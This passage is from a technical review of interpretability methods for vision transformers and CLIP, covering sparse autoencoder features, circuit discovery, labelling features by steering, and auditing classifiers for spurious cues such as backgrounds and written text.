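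score = (v · a₁)(t · a₁) + (v · a₂)(t · a₂) + …

The largest terms are the explanation for the prediction. On 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, removing the largest term changed 5.9% of predictions, and removing the ten largest changed 16.9%. Removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%.

The experiment removes terms from EZPC's score and leaves CLIP's activations untouched, so it doesn't support Ozdemir and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP uses these concepts causally to make its decisions. EZPC was trained to imitate CLIP and gives the same answer on 92.9% of the images, but two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

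The random control isn't matched for size either. The ten largest terms are positive because of how they were selected, so removing them has to lower the score. Ten random terms are mostly much smaller. The gap between 16.9% and 1.4% therefore shows that large terms matter more than small ones. A better control would remove random concepts until the score had fallen by the same amount.

The concept directions may also no longer match their names, because training moved them. The average cosine between a learned direction and its original text vector is 0.65, which is lower than the average of 0.69 between the original text vectors for two *different* concepts. A cosine of 0.65 therefore doesn't show that the direction for "feathers" still represents feathers. Ozdemir and colleagues' better evidence is the images that activate some of the directions most, such as pictures of birds for "large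 wings".

### Circuits of features

Ablating one feature at a time says little about how features work together. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains an SAE on every layer of three vision transformers and looks for circuits, small sets of features that together produce a prediction. It estimates the importance of a connection from feature u to feature d in the next layer as

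(change in the class score per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − median of u)

The method starts at the last layer and keeps the features that matter most to the class score. It then works back to the first layer, keeping the features in each layer that connect most strongly to those already chosen.

The importance values are only estimates from the network's gradients, so the circuits need testing by real ablations. Removed features take their median values. Let m be the class score minus the average score of all classes. Faithfulness measures how much of m the circuit produces by itself:

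faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Completeness is the same formula applied to the model *without* the circuit, so a good circuit has a low score. The third measure, causality, is the average percentage fall in the circuit's features in later layers when its features in one layer are removed. The table gives results on 1,500 ImageNet images, averaged over circuits of different sizes, with results for random sets of features in brackets.

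| Measure (%) | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1 (30.2) | 85.1 (27.5) | 82.3 (27.0) |
| Share lost without the circuit | 99.6 (78.1) | 99.8 (90.1) | 99.7 (84.4) |
| Causality | 54.5 (35.6) | 54.8 (33.9) | 53.8 (31.1) |

Faithfulness clearly separates the circuits from random sets, and it is the best evidence that the method finds features that matter. The second row is weaker evidence, despite looking more impressive, because removing random features does nearly as much damage. The causality scores suggest that the chosen features influence one another, although random sets score about 60% as high.

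SAE features also made better circuits than ordinary neurons did. The best neuron circuits had a faithfulness of 61.4% in the supervised transformer and 32.4% in CLIP. But none of these measures uses the features' names, so shuffling a circuit's labels would not change its score.

### Labelling a feature by steering it

An intervention can also supply a feature's label. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its vectors to a language model. They give the encoder a plain white image and add αdₖ to the activations at every position in one layer. They then ask the language model to describe the element highlighted in the image, and use its answer as the label. This takes a single pass through the model and needs no probing set, except for the 500 features used to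 choose α.

Ferrando and colleagues compared these labels with ones the same language model wrote after seeing the five images that most activate a feature, with the inactive patches covered. A third method both showed the model the five images and steered the feature. The table covers SAEs with 8,192 features from the middle layers of two models. Overlap is the intersection over union between the regions where the feature is active and the regions a segmentation model finds for the label. The AUC uses generated pictures of the label, as in CoSy.

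| Label from | Gemma 3, overlap | Gemma 3, AUC | InternVL3, overlap | InternVL3, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top five images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Both | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |

Labels from steering alone match those from the top images on overlap but do worse on AUC, and the combination does best. AUC isn't an entirely fair test of steering, because it measures what activates the feature, while a steering label describes what the feature makes the language model report. Both descriptions could be right and still differ, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' "trade war" example.

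A language model asked to describe a highlighted element may invent one. When shown the white image without steering, the largest version of Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight, though the two smaller versions correctly reported a blank image. Ferrando and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure for 1,000 features, using random directions of the same length. The resulting labels had an AUC of 0.44 and an overlap of 0.149, compared with 0.69 and 0.204 for the real labels. The real labels clearly depend on the features, but random directions already give an overlap of about 0.15, so that is the baseline for the overlap scores in the table.

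The main advantage of steering on a blank image is that the image has no other content to confuse with the feature. For one feature, the top images produced the label "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features on which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In Gemma 3, when coloured overlays marked the active regions, the top images produced an animal label for 125 features that steering labelled as background. When the inactive patches were covered instead, this happened for only 23. The drop suggests that covering the rest of the image removes most of these errors, but the counts don't show how common the errors are overall, because the features were chosen for the disagreement between the methods.

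Steering can't correct an error in a feature's direction. The decoder direction of the boat classifier's feature is closest to "boat", although only water activates the feature. If a language model interpreted that direction as CLIP's text encoder does, steering with it on the white image would produce the label "boat". Steering and labeling from top images are probably most useful together. Labels from top images scored better when steering had produced a similar label, so looking for disagreements between the two methods is an easy way to find labels worth checking.

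### Whether a good label predicts control

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features with clear labels are also effective for changing the output, using SAEs with 65,536 features. A feature counts as interpretable if its best CLIP-Dissect score is above average for the SAE, and as steerable if its steering score, which measures how well steering brings out the concept in the output, is above average. UnCLIP generates a new image from an image's CLIP vector, and the two LLaVA models answer questions about images. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

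| Model | Both | Interpretable only | Steerable only | Neither | Steerable, among interpretable features | Steerable, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLIP | 11.88% | 14.53% | 42.76% | 30.84% | 45% | 58% |
| LLaVA with CLIP | 18.84% | 19.87% | 25.03% | 36.26% | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 19.82% | 23.35% | 23.75% | 33.07% | 46% | 42% |

In UnCLIP, 11.88% of the features are both interpretable and steerable, 14.53% are only interpretable, and 42.76% are only steerable. Interpretable features are therefore less likely to be steerable than the rest (45% against 58%). In both LLaVA models, interpretable features are slightly more likely to be steerable. The correlations between the two yes-or-no judgements are −0.12 for UnCLIP and 0.08 and 0.04 for the LLaVA models, so a good label is almost no help in predicting whether steering a feature will work.

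The exact shares depend on the cutoffs, which are averages. An average is an arbitrary boundary, and a few extreme scores can move it. For LLaVA with CLIP, Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a lower cutoff for steering, the average score of ordinary neurons without an SAE (0.173 instead of 0.232). With this cutoff, 75% of the interpretable features and 71% of the poorly labeled ones count as steerable, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4. Nobody has published the same calculation for UnCLIP, where a different cutoff might reduce or reverse the difference.

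Interpretability here also means a high CLIP-Dissect score, so a feature with a clear meaning that CLIP-Dissect can't name counts as uninterpretable. This could explain some of the features that steer well without a good label, but not those with good labels that steer badly. The rest of the model may make little use of those features. Steerability seems to depend on the rest of the model. For 1,329 concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues trained into both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation between the two models' steering scores was only 0.06, although the two also use different versions and layers of CLIP.

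Similarly, in the driving model from the previous section, a feature's response to an image edit poorly predicted its effect on braking. Both results are reasons to measure a feature's effect on the output directly instead of inferring it from the label.

### Whether an ablation carries over to another SAE

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a second run on the same model produces different features. If removing the water feature from one SAE lowers the boat score, it would be reassuring if the closest feature in another SAE had the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by training five SAEs for each of three settings, identical except for the random start. Li paired each feature with one in every other SAE so that the decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall, then ablated the two features separately.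 If δ₁ and δ₂ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, the error is

(sum of ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² over the images) / (sum of ‖δ₁‖² over the images)

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second ablation only just passes if its effect is identical to the first's except that it is half as large.

| Encoder and layer | SAE features | Active at once | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
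|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The cutoff affects these shares, but the overall result stays the same. With cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5, the shares range from 7.5% to 16.3% in the first row and from 61% to 75% in the last. The passes aren't due to chance. When Li shuffled the pairs, none of 4,608 passed, and neither did any pair in which the second SAE had random decoder directions.

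Similar directions aren't enough for a pass, because two features can point the same way and be active on different patches. Li shows that the error at the edited layer itself is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations over all patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. For two equally strong features with c = 0.98 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.57 = 0.43. They fail despite almost identical directions. This error takes much less computation than running the later layers, and it predicted the result correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it did about as well on a new sample of features.

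To test whether a failed feature had split into several features in the other SAE, Li replaced it with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features. This made few of the failures pass, and in the first setting the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345.

The results in the table might improve with more training data or fewer active features. Li trained each SAE on about a million patches, whereas Stevens and colleagues used 100 million, and more data might make features more stable. The settings with fewer active features also did better, but the three settings differ in several ways, so we can't tell whether sparsity is the reason.

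Li also wanted to know whether features that pass keep their names in the other SAE, but the available annotations covered too few features to tell. If a pair fails, a claim about "the water feature" may hold for only one SAE. The model may still use the concept, since two SAEs may divide the same information about water differently. Before relying on such a claim, an engineer could train a second SAE, find the matching feature and repeat the ablation.

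## Finding spurious cues in practice

A spurious cue is a property that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of what the answer means, as water is for the boat classifier. To find one, an engineer needs a label that suggests the cue and an intervention that tests whether the output depends on it.

### Suppressing known cues in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP model and used them to counter three known shortcuts.

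- **Backgrounds.** The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, but most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land.
- **Hair colour.** CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. In the usual task, which *SegDebias* (2025) describes, a model predicts hair colour and may rely on gendered facial features. Joseph and colleagues reversed this, so the task was to predict gender (which the dataset records as male or female) and blond hair was the cue.
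- **Written text.** If someone writes "tiger" on a picture of something else, CLIP may classify it as a tiger.

Splitting the images in two classes by whether the cue is present gives four groups. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four, shows how badly a model does when the cue suggests the wrong class. On Waterbirds, CLIP classified 68.8% of all images correctly but only 22.4% of those in its worst group.

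To choose features for the first two tasks, Joseph and colleagues split the training images by whether they contained the cue. They kept every feature whose mean activation was at least a threshold τ higher on the images with the cue, then set these features to zero in one layer at a time. The images that most activated these features showed blond hair, or land and water backgrounds.

Joseph and colleagues used separate validation images to choose τ in two ways. In the strict version, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. Each row of the table uses the layer and SAE with the highest worst-group accuracy.

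| Ablated | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Chosen SAE features, strict | 93.6% | 81.1% | 69.0% | 24.6% |
| Chosen SAE features, relaxed | 94.7% | 86.7% | 70.1% | 36.6% |
| Chosen neurons, relaxed | 93.5% | 80.6% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Random SAE features, relaxed | 92.9% | 78.9% | 68.8% | 22.6% |

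The strict gains are tiny. The percentages are consistent with worst groups of 180 faces and 642 birds, so the ablation corrected a net 6 faces and 14 birds. Picking the best of many layers and SAEs also makes the gains look larger than they would be on new images. The main results table combines two SAEs in one row. For layer 2 on Waterbirds, it lists one SAE's overall accuracy of 71.95% next to another's worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, but the first SAE lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

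The relaxed gain of 14 points on Waterbirds is too large to be luck. The random control adds little evidence, though, because random SAE features are inactive on most images.

The selection rule may explain why so many layers showed no gain on Waterbirds. Water birds usually appear over water in the training images, so a feature that responds to the birds is also more active on images with water. The rule would select that feature, and removing it would harm the classifier. Comparing water birds over water with water birds over land would avoid this problem.

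Other methods have also removed background information from CLIP. Gentile and colleagues chose directions in the model's weights whose labels named backgrounds and removed them. This improved both overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's final vectors improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%.

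### Suppressing written text

Feature selection was cleaner for written text, because Joseph and colleagues could add words to ordinary ImageNet pictures and compare each picture with its altered copy. They selected last-layer features that were more active on the altered copies and added others with similar decoder directions, for a total of 495 of the SAE's 49,152 features.

Ablating these SAE features raised accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading text from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. An earlier defence, which adds a learned prefix to the class names, scored 73%, 66% and 83%, so ablation did better on only the second set, although Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance. Using both defences together gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

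Later work looked for the attention heads that carry information about written text into the class token. *Dyslexify* (2025) sets the contributions of such heads to zero. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a dictionary of sparse features with a separate encoder for each head. They then looked for heads whose features respond to patches with text and are active on images that have little else in common. Redirecting these heads' attention from the patches to the class token improved accuracy on misleading pictures by up to 46.9% and lowered it on ordinary ones by at most 1%. A refined version intervenes only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text.

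### Measuring what each feature adds to a CLIP score

Joseph and colleagues knew which cues to look for, while *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) searches for unknown ones by estimating how much each SAE feature contributes to CLIP's score for an image-text pair.

The cosine between a feature's decoder direction, projected into the shared space, and the text vector is the same for every image, even those on which the feature is inactive. Dreyer and colleagues instead estimate how far the score would fall on a particular image if the feature's activation a were zero:

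attribution = a × (change in the score per unit of a)

If one small term in CLIP's last layer is negligible, the attribution is a positive multiple of

a × [cos(v, t) − y cos(v, x)]

where v is the feature's projected direction, t the text vector, x the image vector and y the image's score, cos(x, t). Suppose that cos(v, t) is 0.2, y is 0.3 and cos(v, x) is 0.8. The bracket is then 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, so the feature slightly *lowers* this image's score, although its projection has a positive cosine with the text. The subtraction is necessary because cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a feature raises the score only if it turns the image vector towards the text.

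To test the attributions, Dreyer and colleagues ablated the ten highest-ranked features one after another on images from 100 ImageNet classes. The score fell faster when they ranked the features by attribution than by projection alone. A feature's average attribution was useful only if it came from images of the right class. Projection did better than averages from random images.

The search for unexpected cues compared two groups of images. For each ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues recorded every feature's usual attribution on images of that class. They then took images from *other* classes that still scored high for the class name, and flagged features whose attribution was more than three standard deviations above the usual value. After inspecting these features by hand, they sorted the failures into four kinds:

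| Kind of failure | Cases | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | 76 | "Crane" matches both the bird and the machine |
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Egyptian cat" can match images that fit only part of the name |
| Written text | 21 | Words in the image match the class name |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | The image shows something that often accompanies the class |

In the "crane" case, a feature for construction machinery may be working correctly and have the right label. The problem is the ambiguous class name, so rewriting the name should help more than ablating the feature. Longer descriptions raised the AUC for separating real class members from misleading images by 0.135 for words with two meanings and by 0.060 for compound nouns. They made no difference for spurious correlations.

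### A red tint in photographs of skin

Dreyer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the image vectors of a medical CLIP model to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Two of the most influential SAE features seemed to respond to a red or pink background and contributed an average of 4.9% and 2.8% to the output. Both features counted as evidence against melanoma.

Doubling the red channel of the test images lowered accuracy on melanoma from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. If the edit had only damaged the images, accuracy should have fallen on both. The classifier therefore depends on redness. However, the edit reddened both the lesion and its surroundings, so it doesn't confirm that the background is the cue. Reddening only the skin around the lesion would test this, and doubling the blue channel would show whether any strong tint has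 the same effect.

To repair the classifier, Dreyer and colleagues averaged the vectors of non-melanoma images on which one of the red features was strongly active, and did the same for those on which it was weakly active. The difference between the two averages gave a "red" direction. They added random amounts of it to the training vectors to make redness less predictive of the answer, then retrained the classifier. Doubling the red channel now lowered accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 before the repair.

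After retraining, the feature counted as evidence *for* melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if the feature reflects the redness of the lesion itself. This is another reason to doubt that "red background" fully describes the feature.

### Describing the evidence instead of the image

A label for a whole image can miss the evidence for the model's decision. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a cat in a photograph with cushions. Text-to-Concept, which translates the classifier's vector for the whole image into CLIP's space, produces the explanation "cushions". Their own method, TEXTER, produces "whisker spots". It has four steps:

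1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the predicted class, and keep the top six.
2. Generate a synthetic image, called a concept image, that activates these six features as strongly as possible.
3. Run the concept image through the classifier and translate the resulting vector into CLIP's space.
4. Pick the closest phrases from a list of about 130.

The SAE is essential for vision transformers. With it, a standard vision transformer assigned 99% of the concept images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph, compared with 11% when the method used ordinary neurons. For ResNet-50, the SAE lowered the percentage from 92% to 83%. A high percentage isn't surprising, since the method chose features for raising that class's score. It shows that those features are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the phrase describes them correctly.

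Yamauchi and colleagues also found that TEXTER's phrases fit the concept images better than Text-to-Concept's did. The comparison is biased towards TEXTER, because TEXTER generates the concept images and selects phrases to match them.

The list of phrases also makes spurious cues harder to find. A language model given only the class name writes 100 of the phrases, and it will mostly describe what cats look like. A vision-language model given the photograph writes the other 30. If a classifier recognised cats by their cushions, TEXTER could report this only if "cushions" was on the list. "Whisker spots" is a more plausible explanation than "cushions", but painting out each in turn would be a better test than judging plausibility.

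TEXTER can also explain a class that the model didn't predict. In one photograph, a classifier labeled a water snake as a stick insect. The phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", which suggests that the classifier had misidentified twigs as an insect's limbs. The phrases for "water snake" included "slithering through vegetation". An engineer could check the explanation by removing the twigs and seeing whether the prediction changes.

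### When CLIP scores an absent concept as present

Many methods in this and earlier sections use CLIP to judge what an image contains. CLIP can give an absent concept a high score because the concept's usual surroundings are in the image, an error called concept hallucination. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) studies how this error affects concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores.

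One experiment compared images of the same class in which a typical part, such as the wheel of a Model T car, was or wasn't visible. On ImageNet, the average CLIP score for the part was 19.35 when it was visible, 19.18 when it wasn't, and 14.82 for images of an unrelated class. The score therefore reflected whether objects of that class usually have the part, but hardly whether the part was visible. Sets of images without the part had the higher average in 40% of comparisons on ImageNet and on photographs of monuments, and in 50% on birds. Guessing would give 50%. Close-ups were more common among images without the part and may partly explain this result by raising their scores.

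The proposed remedy, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), divides the CLIP score among the model's attention heads and the image patches. It then weights each head by how well its map overlaps with human or automatic outlines of the concepts in a set of training images, so heads that tend to highlight the concept itself count more than those that highlight its surroundings. The table shows how well the score separates images with and without the part, and how accurate a concept bottleneck model is when it uses that score.

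| Dataset | AUC, CLIP | AUC, CHILI | Accuracy, CLIP | Accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| Birds | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

CHILI lowers accuracy by at most 0.75 points, but even the corrected scores are only slightly better than chance at detecting whether a part is visible. The drop may be small partly because the scores still contain much of the context. Human annotations or an object detector are safer than CLIP for checking a label.

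### A procedure for auditing a model

These methods catch different errors, so an engineer who suspects a spurious cue should combine them. For the boat classifier, the steps would be as follows.

1. **Propose labels.** List candidate cues from several methods, such as the images that activate each important feature, the words nearest to its direction, and the features with unusually high attributions. This catches cues that nobody suspected. The list should be long, because the right cue often isn't at the top. Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, ranked about 160,000 phrases by how strongly adding each one to a general description, such as "bird", moved its text vector towards one of a classifier's answers. On deliberately biased versions of CelebA, the strongest cue came first in 21% of cases and was in the top five in 37%. On Waterbirds, it was in the top five in 71%.

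2. **Check the labels on new images.** Measure the feature's activation on boats with and without water, and on water with and without boats. This catches labels that are too broad or too narrow, or that fit only the original probing set. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, makes a similar check on the model's output. It generates pictures of an object with and without the suspected cue, and revises its conclusion if the scores don't differ enough. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

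3. **Edit the image.** Paint out the water and leave the boat in place, then measure both the feature's activation and the boat score. This catches labels that name something which merely accompanies the real cause, such as "boat" for a feature that responds to water. A drop in the boat score also shows that the classifier depends on water.

4. **Intervene on the feature.** Ablate the water feature on the unedited versions of the same photographs. This catches features that respond to water but don't affect the boat score.

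5. **Compare with controls.** Edit an equally large area of sky, ablate other features with similar activations, and check that the score for "piano" stays the same. This catches effects that come from damaging the image or the model. If the engineer tried many layers or thresholds, a final measurement on images that played no part in the choice will catch gains that were only luck.

If painting out the water lowers the boat score but ablating the feature doesn't, the classifier probably gets its information about water from other features, and the engineer should go back to the first step to look for them. If ablating the feature lowers the score but painting out the water doesn't, the feature probably carries something else the classifier uses, and the label "water" is wrong or incomplete.
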